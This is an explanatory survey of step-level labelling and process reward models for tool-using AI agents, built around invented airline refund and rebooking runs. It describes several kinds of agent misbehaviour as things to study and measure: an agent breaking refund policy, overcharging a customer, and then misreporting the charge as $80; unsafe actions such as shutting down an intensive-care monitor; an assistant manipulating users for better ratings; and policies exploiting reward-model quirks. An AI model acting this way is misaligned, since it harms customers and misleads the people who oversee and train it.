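# Step-level labels and process reward models for tool-using AI agents

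## Agents, trajectories and rewards for single steps

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that takes actions to carry out a task, such as searching the web, running commands on a computer or changing a customer's booking. Most tasks require a long series of these actions. A step-level label records whether a single action in the series helped, made no difference or did harm. A process reward model produces such judgements automatically, as scores. Researchers use both to find where agents go wrong, and to train agents on more precise feedback than whether a task succeeded or failed.

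### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

*TRCA* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes an agent as a language model, called the policy, coupled with an execution harness. The policy produces only text. When that text contains a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments), the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The policy then reads the whole conversation so far and writes its next message. This loop continues until the policy gives a final answer or the conversation ends.

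Take an invented case. An airline lets an agent handle refunds, and its instructions allow a refund on the cheapest fare only within 24 hours of booking. A customer writes that she booked this morning and wants her money back. The agent works through six messages:

1. It calls a tool that looks up her profile and finds the reservation number.
2. It tells her that she qualifies for a refund, without opening the reservation to check the date.
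3. It calls the tool that cancels the reservation and pays out the refund.
4. It tells her that the money is on its way.
5. She asks about luggage on another trip, and it looks up that second reservation.
6. It gives her the correct luggage allowance.

She had in fact booked three days earlier, so the refund broke the airline's rule and the task counts as failed.

The full record of such a run is a trajectory: the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. *Self-Credit* (2026), another paper on agent training, writes it down formally. Given a query Q, the policy produces at each turn t some reasoning I_t and an action a_t, and receives an observation o_t from the environment. At the last turn T it gives a final answer a_T. The trajectory is then

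((I_0, a_0, o_0), …, (I_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, o_{T−1}), (I_T, a_T)),

and it earns one reward R(a_T, Q), which is either 0 or 1. For the airline's agent a checker would look at the bookings database instead of a final answer, but it would still return a single verdict on the whole run.

There is no settled rule for cutting a trajectory into steps. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent runs by hand, report that the smallest unit an annotator should look at is uncertain. One could cut at each line of reasoning or at each tool call. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, treat each agent message as a step, including any tool call it contains. "Step" has that meaning from here on. The airline run has six steps. The customer's messages and the tool results are not steps and get no labels, but they are the evidence for judging the steps around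 them. One drawback of this definition is that a message with several tool calls gets only one label for all of them.

### One result for many steps

An outcome reward depends only on how the run ended. An outcome reward model learns to predict that result, so it scores a trajectory as a whole. A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps. A judge is any model used to label steps, whether a suitably prompted general language model or a trained PRM.

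Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the result, but one number then has to be divided among many steps, a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. In the common training method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy attempts the same task several times, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so before any rescaling each action in a successful run gets 0.75 and each action in a failed run gets −0.25. In the airline run, the look-up in step 1 and the correct luggage answer in step 6 would get −0.25, the same as the unchecked promise in step 2. *TRACE* (2026) sets out to replace this shared credit with separate credit for each tool call.

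Luck can also make a bad step look good. If the customer had told the truth, the same unchecked promise would have led to a correct refund, and training would have reinforced the habit of not checking. Over very many attempts, such accidents partly cancel out because careful steps appear more often in successful runs. But long runs take a lot of time and compute to repeat, and most attempts at hard tasks fail somewhere, so one more failure provides little information.

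Some newer methods extract a finer signal from outcomes alone, for example by comparing what happened after several attempts reached the same state. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which all get their step signal from the outcomes of a group of attempts, from direct judgement of a step. Step labels are direct judgements, so a person or model must decide what a good step is. A learned judge also makes errors of its own. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit quirks of the PRM without reasoning any better.

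### Where step labels came from

Early work on rewarding single steps used school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right final answer contained a wrong step.

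The two approaches produced similar rates of wrong final answers. A model trained to imitate written solutions got 22.3% wrong, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the imitation model's contained a mistake, compared with 19.8% of the reinforcement learning model's. One of these solutions used the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks for two days. The gap in reasoning errors is less certain than these figures suggest, because the raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw gives 4.8% for the imitation model and 7.9% for the reinforcement learning model, while counting all mistakes that either rater saw gives 18.0% and 31.7%.

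Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The PRM added little to what an outcome reward model already provided, apparently because the outcome model had also learned to check the steps, perhaps because that is easier than working out the answer. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

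Six months later Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. They tested each reward model by Best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem, keeping the one the reward model ranks highest and checking whether its answer is right. They did not train the solver on the scores. The PRM beat the outcome reward model at every N, and with up to 1,860 samples per problem it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

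These two reward models were trained on different data, so the large-scale comparison alone cannot show that the step labels made the difference. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, changing only the kind of supervision, and process supervision again performed better at every dataset size. In that experiment, the large PRM supplied the step labels in place of people. They attribute the earlier near-tie to scale, since the two approaches perform similarly when there are few step labels and many outcome labels.

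PRM800K's labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and the paper explains the neutral label in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. The appendix describes a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also moves the solution forward, and every other step is negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral according to the main text but negative under a strict reading of the appendix. This hardly mattered for the paper's purposes, because the team could decide afterwards how to count the neutral labels. Counting them as positive gave the 78.2%, and counting them as negative gave 77.4%, a difference of four problems in 500.

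After an early phase that covered about 5% of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. In that phase, labellers had rated several alternatives at each step and continued from an acceptable one, but many solutions got stuck in long stretches of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. For the rest of the data, the team generated whole solutions beforehand. Stopping at the first mistake also made outcome and process supervision easier to compare. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For a wrong one, both show that a mistake exists, and the process labels add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Stopping also kept the human effort comparable, because without an answer key a labeller has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

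As a result, PRM800K has almost no labels for steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues had earlier labelled all such steps incorrect. Either choice is tolerable for a short calculation, but in the airline run the first would leave the luggage answer in step 6 unlabelled, and the second would label it incorrect.

To avoid the cost of human labels, later researchers mostly estimated a step's value from rollouts, sampling continuations from that point and measuring how often they succeeded. Others built benchmarks for the models that judge steps, such as ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest error in a mathematical solution. Researchers then developed PRMs for web agents and other interactive tasks.

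### What changes when the steps are actions

Uesato and colleagues noted that their distinction between process and outcome feedback applies to any sequence of actions, and that mathematics was probably the easy case. A wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound steps. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings. That argument implies that step labels have more to offer for agents than for mathematics, but they are also harder to give for agents.

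An agent's actions can be irreversible. A solver who spots a slip in the algebra can redo the line, but, as Fan and colleagues point out, an agent may be unable to undo sending a mistaken email or deleting an essential file. In step 3 of the airline run, the agent paid out money. The problem is less serious for some actions, such as a fruitless encyclopedia search, which only wastes time.

The agent's observations are also uncertain. A valid web address may return an error, a search may turn up an outdated page, and a customer may misremember a date. A judge therefore has to consider what the agent could have known when it took the step, and whether it should have checked. *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with models that retrieve documents as they reason, calls for checking each step's logic separately from whether the retrieved passages support the step.

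Agents also have to explore, because they often do not know in advance how a tool behaves or where to find a piece of information. In PRM800K, neutral steps mostly added nothing to the solution. For an agent, a search that finds nothing may be the only way to learn that nothing is there, and labeling it as bad would discourage necessary work. Conversely, a tool call can work and still break a rule, as the refund in step 3 did.

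Finally, several routes may be equally good. The airline's agent could have asked for the reservation number instead of looking it up. Mathematics has this problem too, and Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers to avoid biasing them towards one path. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) holds that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from how the run turns out. That seems too strong, because we can tell that step 2 of the airline run should have opened the reservation without seeing how the run ended, though many other steps are less obvious.

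### AgentProcessBench

AgentProcessBench, which a group led from Renmin University of China released in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to have people label such steps. It contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps, each labelled +1 (helpful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (harmful). The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, 50 from each, and five models attempted every task, so readers can compare the models on the same tasks.

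| Source | Kind of task | Tools | Runs: succeeded / failed | Average steps: succeeded / failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles | Search in a local copy of Wikipedia | 161 / 89 | 2.7 / 5.2 |
| GAIA | Research questions for a general assistant | Web search, web browsing, command line for local files | 83 / 167 | 4.0 / 7.8 |
| BFCL (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) | Requests over several turns that call for the right functions | The benchmark's own functions | 102 / 148 | 11.5 / 9.6 |
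| τ²-Bench | Customer-service conversations under company rules | The benchmark's own tools | 126 / 124 | 12.6 / 15.8 |

Each source contributes the same number of trajectories, but the number of steps varies widely. Based on the table's averages, τ²-Bench supplies about 40% of the steps and HotpotQA about 10%, so any figure computed over all steps gives extra weight to customer service. The airline case is a τ²-Bench-style task. HotpotQA and most of GAIA involve looking things up, and irreversible actions occur mainly in the other half of the data.

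The five policies are Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. They range from a small open model to what was then a leading commercial one. All date from 2025, and stronger agents may well fail in other ways. Fan and colleagues chose tasks that differed from one another as much as possible, by comparing numerical representations of the task descriptions, so the tasks are not a random sample of their sources. The tools are all text-based, so the dataset has no agents that operate a graphical interface.

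## Labelling a step as helpful, neutral or harmful

A label in AgentProcessBench combines two judgements, whether the step is right and whether it moves the task forward. Fan and colleagues define the three values as follows:

- **+1** goes to a step that is factually correct and clearly advances the task. Calling the right tool qualifies, as does reading its output correctly, supplying a fact or decision that reduces uncertainty, or noticing an earlier mistake and repairing it.
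- **0** goes to a step that is reasonable but achieves little. The agent may have run into a failure outside its control, such as an error from a valid web address. It may have repeated what everyone already knew, or done something whose effect is too unclear to call good or bad.
- **−1** goes to a step that is factually wrong or counterproductive. Misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a rule and repeating a failed action without changing approach all count.

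Roughly one step in twenty is labelled zero. The share is about 10% in failed HotpotQA and GAIA runs and between 2.6% and 6.7% in every other group. This fits the label's purpose, since an agent searching for information has more opportunities to try things that lead nowhere than one working through a company's booking system.

### Rules for the hard cases

Under these definitions, the right label for many steps is open to argument. Fan and colleagues settle several of these cases in their prompt for judge models. The human annotators had their own tutorial and test, so the prompt is best read as evidence of how the team understood its definitions.

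A tool call that fails for outside reasons, such as a timeout, typically gets 0 if the attempt was reasonable. If the agent repeats the failed call with no meaningful change, the label typically drops to −1. This second rule allows exceptions because trying again is often the right response to a timeout, whereas resending the same badly formed request is pointless. The prompt does not specify how many retries warrant a −1.

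A search that finds nothing can still be labelled +1. If the task is to establish that no document in an archive mentions a certain name, every empty result is progress. Fan and colleagues list the distinction between acceptable exploration (0), redundant attempts (−1) and necessary exhaustive search (+1) as a common source of error for judge models. The three can look identical in isolation, so a labeller has to know what the task required.

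A redundant restatement gets 0. A greeting achieves just as little, but by convention it gets +1 if it is in the agent's first message, and only then.

A step is labelled −1 if it breaks any rule in the agent's instructions, except for a few formatting rules that don't affect what happens to the customer. A step does not get −1 just because the agent writes to the user while calling a tool, makes several tool calls at once, skips its written reasoning before a call or leaves out the tags around that reasoning.

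Another rule gives +1 to a step that carries out a specific instruction from the user, even if it strays from the overall goal. In the refund run described earlier, this rule conflicts with the one on policy, because the customer asked for a refund that the airline's policy forbade. The prompt has no order of precedence, but its policy rule covers "any violation", so −1 is the natural reading. On that reading, the rule on user instructions still gives +1 to harmless detours, such as looking up the luggage allowance for another trip.

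The prompt also allows a score of 0 for a step containing a false statement that nobody relies on. For example, an agent looking for the director of a film might get the year of release wrong in passing and never use it. If later reasoning or actions depend on the false statement, the step gets −1. This rule only makes sense if reliance by the user counts too. Taken literally, it would excuse any false statement in the agent's last message, because no step comes after it, even though the user often acts on that message.

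### An airline rebooking, step by step

In another invented run, a customer asks an airline's agent to move her booking to a later flight for less than $100 extra. The agent sends eight messages. The labels below are local, meaning that each reflects only the step's own merits, not mistakes inherited from earlier steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Local label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | +1 | It needs these details and uses the right tool |
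| 2 | Searches for flights, but the search times out | 0 | The call was reasonable and the failure came from outside |
| 3 | Searches again and gets results | +1 | It now has the flights and their prices |
| 4 | Reads a $180 surcharge as $80 and quotes $80 | −1 | It misreads the tool's output |
| 5 | Asks the customer to confirm payment | +1 | It seeks consent before spending her money |
| 6 | Books the change, and the tool reports a $180 charge | +1 | It carries out a confirmed instruction with a valid call |
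| 7 | Answers an unrelated baggage question correctly | +1 | It gives the customer what she asked for |
| 8 | Reports an $80 charge | −1 | It contradicts the tool result from step 6 |

Five of the eight steps get +1, but the customer has paid $180 after setting a $100 limit, and she believes she paid $80.

The labels for steps 5 and 6 are the most debatable. Both steps get a local label of +1 because asking for consent and then booking would have been right if the $80 price had been correct. A stricter labeller could object that an agent should reread the price before spending someone's money, and count the failure to do so in step 6 as a new mistake. The labels in the table assume that an agent makes no new mistake by trusting its own earlier reading. The error-propagation rule determines whether the two steps should still lose their +1 because of step 4.

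Step 8 repeats the $80 from step 4, but it gets its own −1 because the booking tool had just reported $180. A labeller who had never seen step 4 would still mark step 8 as wrong. If the tool had confirmed the booking without giving an amount, the $80 in step 8 would have been a mistake carried over from step 4, and step 8 would not have been labelled −1.

### How much hindsight the labels allow

The prompt requires judges to assess each step using only the information available up to that point in the trajectory. Labels therefore don't depend on luck, so the unchecked promise in the refund run deserves −1 whether or not the customer was telling the truth.

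Steps 2 and 3 of the rebooking run show that the rule cannot be completely strict. The agent sent the same search twice and could not know either time whether it would go through. The labels differ only because the tool returned different results. A step's own tool result must therefore count as evidence, even though it arrives after the agent has acted. This much hindsight does little damage, because a search that times out gives the agent nothing to work with, and the labeller can mark it 0 without blaming the agent.

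A more serious conflict concerns what separates 0 from +1. Fan and colleagues write that judge models struggle with neutral steps because the usefulness of many such steps only shows in their later effects. It may depend on whether the agent later uses the evidence it retrieved, or on whether another action would have been enough. A labeller who applies that test has to read ahead, which the rule against hindsight forbids.

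An agent researching a company might open a page on the company's early history that looks relevant but answers no open question at that point. Ten steps later, a date from the page settles the task. A labeller who reads only as far as the page would give the step 0, while one who reads to the end would give it +1, and both could cite Fan and colleagues in support.

The definition of 0 can be made to fit the rule if "impact on task progress" means progress that is visible once the tool's result has arrived. The labeller would then ask whether the agent now has something that it needed, or could reasonably expect to need. The history page would get the same label whether or not the date proves useful. The drawback is that an agent that collects relevant material and ignores it gets as much credit for collecting it as one that uses it. That seems acceptable, because failing to use the material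 is a fault of the later steps.

The allowance for harmless false statements does not fit even then, because nobody can tell at the time whether a later step will rely on the statement. It has to be an explicit exception, under which a false statement gets −1 unless the whole trajectory shows that it had no effect. The benchmark can make this exception because its judges see complete trajectories. A model that scores steps while the agent is still working would have to give −1 and perhaps revise it later.

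### Schemes with only good and bad steps

Much of this trouble comes from the neutral label, and one response is to drop it. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, tests models that judge computer-using agents, which operate desktop software by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. It defines a good step by its effect on the chance of success. Let o_i be the state of the computer before action a_i, and o_{i+1} the state after it. The action is

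- correct if p(success | o_{i+1}, a_i) > p(success | o_i),
- incorrect if p(success | o_{i+1}, a_i) < p(success | o_i),
- redundant if the two are equal.

The team largely left redundant actions out of the benchmark because it had found them much less harmful than incorrect actions and considerably harder to identify reliably. The difficulty may come from the definition, which depends on probabilities that annotators can only estimate by eye. A slight rise, a slight fall and no change look much the same to them.

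The annotators also labelled only key actions. A key good action greatly improves the chance of success, but an agent would be unlikely to choose it. A key bad action looks reasonable but greatly reduces the chance of success. The annotators labelled 182 good and 164 bad actions across 272 runs, or about 1.3 per run. These include bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, so a judge cannot score well by labelling every step according to the run's outcome. But there are too few labels to measure how much of a run the agent wasted or to compare two complete runs step by step.

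A definition based on the chance of success can also disagree with a local label. Before step 6 of the rebooking run, the agent might still have reread the price, or the customer might have questioned it. After step 6, the money was spent and the chance of completing the task within her limit fell sharply, so the step counts as incorrect, although its local label is +1. The chance of success is judged from the agent's situation before each step, including any damage from earlier mistakes. If the task consists only of the rebooking, the correct baggage answer in step 7 doesn't change the chance of success and counts as redundant.

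*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAStepBench, a benchmark that also uses two labels but applies them to every step. It has 5,634 labelled steps from 278 tasks in 177 applications. A step is wrong only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. Taking a detour or ignoring a warning counts as correct if the agent later recovers.

Only about 500 steps, or 9%, are errors by this standard. AgentProcessBench's averages imply that about a third of its steps are labelled −1. That share includes inherited errors, but the tasks and agents also differ, so the narrower definition explains only part of the gap.

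CUAStepBench explicitly lets annotators judge steps in hindsight. This makes its labels easier to defend, because an annotator who marks an error can point to the damage it caused. But the labels miss careless steps that happened to do no harm. In the refund run, the unchecked promise would count as correct if the customer had been telling the truth. An agent that wandered through menus for twenty steps before finding the right one would also be marked as having no errors.

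The judge model that Wan and colleagues trained sorts steps more finely, into nine classes, and a human-written rubric gives each class a score. For comparison with the human labels, six classes count as correct and three as errors.

| Class | Meaning | Score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the task | +0.15 | correct |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where the choice takes knowledge of the application or its icons | +0.10 | correct |
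| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 | correct |
| Neutral | Belongs to the right way of doing the task and fits no other class | 0 | correct |
| Off path | A detour, or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | correct |
| Missed correction | Carries on past a clear sign of trouble | −0.05 | correct |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose result the agent has already seen, for no later purpose | −0.05 | error |
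| Wrong action | Does something wrong that a later step uses or that spoils the final result | −0.15 | error |
| False claim | Claims that an unfinished task is complete, when no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 | error |

AgentProcessBench and the nine-class scheme define "neutral" differently. AgentProcessBench gives +1 to a routine but necessary tool call and 0 to a step that achieves little. The nine-class scheme labels that routine call neutral and scores it 0. Step 1 of the rebooking run would therefore get +1 in AgentProcessBench and 0 in the nine-class scheme, although it counts as a good step in both. Anyone who pools labels from different datasets has to convert them to a common scale first.

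The table also shows that a detour and a pointless repetition both score −0.05, yet a two-way label counts the first as correct and the second as an error. A step counts as a false claim only when no earlier wrong action caused the failure, so step 8 of the rebooking run does not qualify, because the failure goes back to step 4. This rule avoids blaming the agent twice for one failure, but it leaves out the separate harm step 8 did by hiding the overcharge from the customer, who might otherwise have asked to cancel.

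### Harm to the task and unsafe conduct

In AgentProcessBench, a third fruitless attempt at the same search and a breach of the company's privacy rules would both get −1, so the label doesn't show whether a step put anyone at risk. A dangerous step could also avoid a −1 if it did exactly what the user asked.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, judge safety separately. They cut a trajectory short at a point where the next decision matters for safety and have a model write the next thought and action. A panel of three judge models then labels the response in three ways:

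- **Risk detection** is read from the thought. It runs from D0, where the model treats the request as routine, to D3, where it identifies the risk and spells out what could follow.
- **Action type** describes the response. The model can carry out the request (A0), ask for missing information (A1), ask for confirmation (A2), gather more data (A3), propose an alternative (A4) or refuse (A5).
- **Action safety** is either safe or unsafe, depending on whether the action avoids or correctly guards against the risk in that scenario.

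The case for separate labels is that a single scale cannot record both that the agent did what the user wanted and that it should not have done it. Let F be the set of available actions that carry out the request, and S the set that avoid the risk. If F ∩ S contains at least one action, the agent can do the job safely, and refusing outright is safe but unhelpful. If F ∩ S is empty, every action that carries out the request is unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the machine turns out to be running an intensive-care monitor. Scheduling the shutdown would earn +1 under AgentProcessBench's rule on user instructions, even though it is unsafe.

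Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 such decisions. The frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when a safe way to fulfil the request existed, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when none did. For the other general-purpose open-weight models, the range rose from 12.0–21.5% to 57.9–82.6%. Unsafe actions are therefore more common when carrying out the request is itself dangerous, and a label that only measures progress on the request would reward many of them.

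An action's safety needs to be labelled separately from the model's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still acted unsafely about half the time when its reasoning had identified the risk and its consequences. Reasoning is also harder to label. Human annotators agreed on 64% of the risk-detection labels, 78% of the action types and 89% of the safety labels. Part of that difference arises because safety has only two options, which makes chance agreement more likely. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.76 for safety and 0.73 for action type, but only 0.51 for risk detection. The safety label covers only one risk, which the designers described in advance. Someone labelling an ordinary trajectory would first have to work out what the risks were.

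Suppose the risk in the rebooking run is charging the customer more than she agreed to pay. Asking for confirmation, as the agent did in step 5, is normally a safeguard, but her consent to a wrong price does not protect her. Step 6 then overcharges her. Both steps have a local label of +1, but a separate safety label would mark at least step 6 as unsafe.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a single safety verdict and does not label individual steps. Of its 1,000 synthetic runs, 503 are safe and 497 are unsafe. Each unsafe run has one main label for the source of the risk, one for how the agent failed and one for the resulting harm. A run in which the agent refuses a risky request counts as safe, even if the agent leaves the task undone.

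Many of ATBench's categories would be ordinary task errors elsewhere. They include spending money without sufficient confirmation, giving inaccurate information and completing a task correctly but wastefully. One type of harm covers poor performance that wastes resources or misses opportunities. The rebooking run could therefore count as unsafe in ATBench, even though it involved no attacker and no dangerous request. The source would be the agent's own faulty reasoning, the failure would be inaccurate information and the harm would be financial loss. A successful but wasteful run can also count as unsafe in ATBench, although all its detours would be correct steps in CUAStepBench.

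Such broad categories are hard to apply consistently. Three annotators relabelled 50 unsafe runs and matched the benchmark's labels 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 67% of the time on the type of failure. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to categories with similar meanings.

A verdict on the whole run also doesn't show where the danger arose. Some ATBench trajectories are designed so that the agent obtains data or a permission early on, but the risk materialises only several turns later, when the agent uses it. If labellers judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, the early step may be blameless and the later one unsafe. To record that difference, annotators have to label each step for safety as well as for progress on the task, which means making two judgements about every message.

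## Deciding how far an error carries into later steps

Steps 5 and 6 of the rebooking run rely on a price the agent had misread, so they look sound only if the labeller overlooks that mistake. Under its error-propagation rule, AgentProcessBench gives −1 to a mistake and to the later steps that rely on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to independent work.

### The rule applied to the rebooking

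A labeller can apply the rule as a procedure:

1. Label the steps in order, each on its own merits, until one gets −1.
2. Ask of each later step whether it relies on that mistake. If it does, give it −1, however sound it is otherwise.
3. Stop when the agent explicitly corrects the mistake. The correcting step gets +1.
4. Let steps that belong to independent work keep their local labels.

| Step | What the agent does | Local label | Relies on step 4? | Label under the rule |
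|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | +1 | No | +1 |
| 2 | Searches for flights, but the search times out | 0 | No | 0 |
| 3 | Searches again and gets results | +1 | No | +1 |
| 4 | Reads a $180 surcharge as $80 and quotes $80 | −1 | It is the mistake | −1 |
| 5 | Asks the customer to confirm payment | +1 | Yes | −1 |
| 6 | Books the change, and the tool reports a $180 charge | +1 | Yes | −1 |
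| 7 | Answers an unrelated baggage question correctly | +1 | No | +1 |
| 8 | Reports an $80 charge | −1 | Yes, and adds a new mistake | −1 |

Step 5 relies on the misreading because the agent asks the customer to accept the wrong price. Step 6 relies on it because her consent covered only $80. Step 7 does not, because the baggage answer would be the same whatever the flight cost. Relabeling steps 5 and 6 from helpful to harmful lowers the helpful share of the run from 5/8 to 3/8 and raises the harmful share from 2/8 to 4/8.

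If the customer had questioned the price after step 5 and the agent had corrected it by rereading the search results, the correcting step would have earned +1 and the later steps would have kept their local labels.

Fan and colleagues continue the penalty until the agent moves to a new subtask that is independent of the mistake, as it does in step 7. If the booking tool had not reported an amount, the $80 in step 8 would have come only from the earlier mistake. Read literally, the rule would still not penalize step 8, just because a baggage question came in between. It makes more sense to treat independent work as an interruption and to check again whether steps rely on the mistake once the agent returns to the original task.

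### Two wordings that can disagree

AgentProcessBench has two versions of the rule. In the body of the paper, Fan and colleagues penalise later steps that "depend on or are causally related to" the mistake. In their prompt for judge models, they penalise every later step "in the same workflow" unless the agent explicitly acknowledges and corrects the mistake, or the step no longer depends on the wrong assumption and effectively resumes progress towards the task.

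A step can meet one of the second exception's two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose that after step 4 the agent tries to look up the customer's frequent-flyer number, which it would need whichever flight she took, and the look-up times out. The local label is 0. It stays 0 under the paper's wording, because the look-up has nothing to do with the price, but becomes −1 under the prompt's wording, because the look-up is part of the rebooking and brings no progress. If the look-up had worked, its label would have been +1 under either wording.

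The disagreement therefore mostly affects neutral steps after a mistake. If the human annotators followed the paper's wording, a judge model that follows its prompt could be marked wrong on these steps. But this would explain only a small part of judges' errors on neutral steps, which they most often mislabel as +1.

The paper's term "causally related" is too broad. The policy rereads the whole conversation at each step, so almost everything after a mistake is causally related to it in some sense. To be usable, the rule needs a narrower definition of when a step relies on an earlier one.

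### Testing whether a step relies on a mistake

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers such a test, although for models that reason about sound recordings and use no tools. It has 3,872 written chains of reasoning with 23,497 steps, each labelled correct or incorrect. A later step is incorrect if it adopts an earlier false claim as a "load-bearing premise", meaning that its own conclusion depends on the claim. For example, if an early step wrongly reports a barking dog, a later step that chooses an answer because of the bark is incorrect. A step that only restates the reasoning so far, without strengthening the wrong conclusion, is still labelled correct.

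One way to apply the test to an agent is to remove the false claim and check whether the step is still justified. Without the $80 price, neither the request for consent in step 5 nor the booking in step 6 has a basis, but the baggage answer is unaffected.

The exception for restatements is harder to apply. In an example that Zhao and colleagues give to their judge models, a recording has at least three speakers, but the second step lists only two. The third step then says that two speakers can be identified. That is close to a restatement, yet the example treats it as a propagated error. The exception also suits agents less well, because users read their messages. A recap that repeated the $80 price would add nothing to the agent's reasoning, but it could reassure the customer just before she pays.

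An incorrect step in this benchmark also gets an error type, and a propagated error takes the type of the original mistake. In the rebooking run, steps 5 and 6 would count as misread tool output, and nobody would conclude that the agent is bad at asking for consent. But the type doesn't identify the step where the mistake began, so two separate mishearings in one chain get the same labels as one mishearing and a step that relies on it.

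*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates inherited failures from new ones more directly. An agent analyses data over a long series of user requests, 33 per task on average, and each request has a reference answer. The unit of evaluation is therefore a whole turn, which may contain many steps. A turn is a cascade error if the agent's work in it is locally correct but the answer is wrong because of a faulty intermediate result from an earlier turn. The turn still scores zero, and the category only records why it failed.

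By this standard, steps 5 and 6 are cascade errors. Step 8 is not, because the agent had just seen the correct charge. The test is easier to apply in data analysis than in customer service, since a reviewer can compare the agent's code with reference code and see whether only the inputs differ.

Xu and colleagues had a coding agent classify 3,207 failed turns by five models. For each model, between 52% and 69% of failures came from problems specific to long sessions, and cascade errors were the largest group of these. When people classified 200 of the failures without seeing the original labels, they chose the same category 81.5% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75). Each failure has one main category, so a turn with both a bad input and a new bug is counted under only one of them.

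These sessions also show why an earlier error should not be permanently ruled out as a influence just because some later work didn't depend on it. On average, the furthest turn a request depends on is 11.3 turns back, and some requests deliberately return to an older version of the analysis. A mistake can therefore affect an answer long after several unrelated turns have gone well.

### Stopping, labelling locally or keeping two records

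One alternative is to stop labelling at the first error, as PRM800K's labellers did for most of its solutions. Labellers then don't have to decide which steps rely on earlier ones, and no mistake counts twice. But the rebooking run would have labels only for steps 1 to 4, so the false report in step 8 and any later recovery would go unrecorded. This method loses the most information when agents make mistakes early, and in AgentProcessBench a large share of the first errors in the HotpotQA and GAIA runs occur at step 1.

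Stopping at the first error also hides later, unrelated mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 26 runs, a second, causally independent fault also contributed to the failure, not counting problems in the surrounding software. These counts are provisional because a language model, Claude, did the tracing, and the team has not yet measured its agreement with human annotators.

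Another option is to use only local labels. They show which individual decisions were sound, but they can make a failed run look good, as they do with the rebooking. They also require the labeller to treat the mistake as true when judging what follows. This is easy with a misread price but much harder when an agent invents a file and plans its work around the contents, because there is no sensible standard for handling a file that doesn't exist.

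A dataset can avoid this choice by recording each step's local label and, separately, any earlier mistake the step relies on. The table of the rebooking run records both, so readers can use the local labels as they are, find the first error, or derive the labels under the error-propagation rule.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, automate a version of this. They represent a run as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its output. The steps an arrow comes from are the parents of the step it leads to. The method then works through the run in order:

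1. A language model scores the step from 1 to 5, given the outputs of its parents.
2. If the score is below a threshold for that type of step, the step has failed.
3. If none of its parents failed, the failed step is a root cause.
4. If at least one parent failed, the failure is propagated from the parent with the lowest score.

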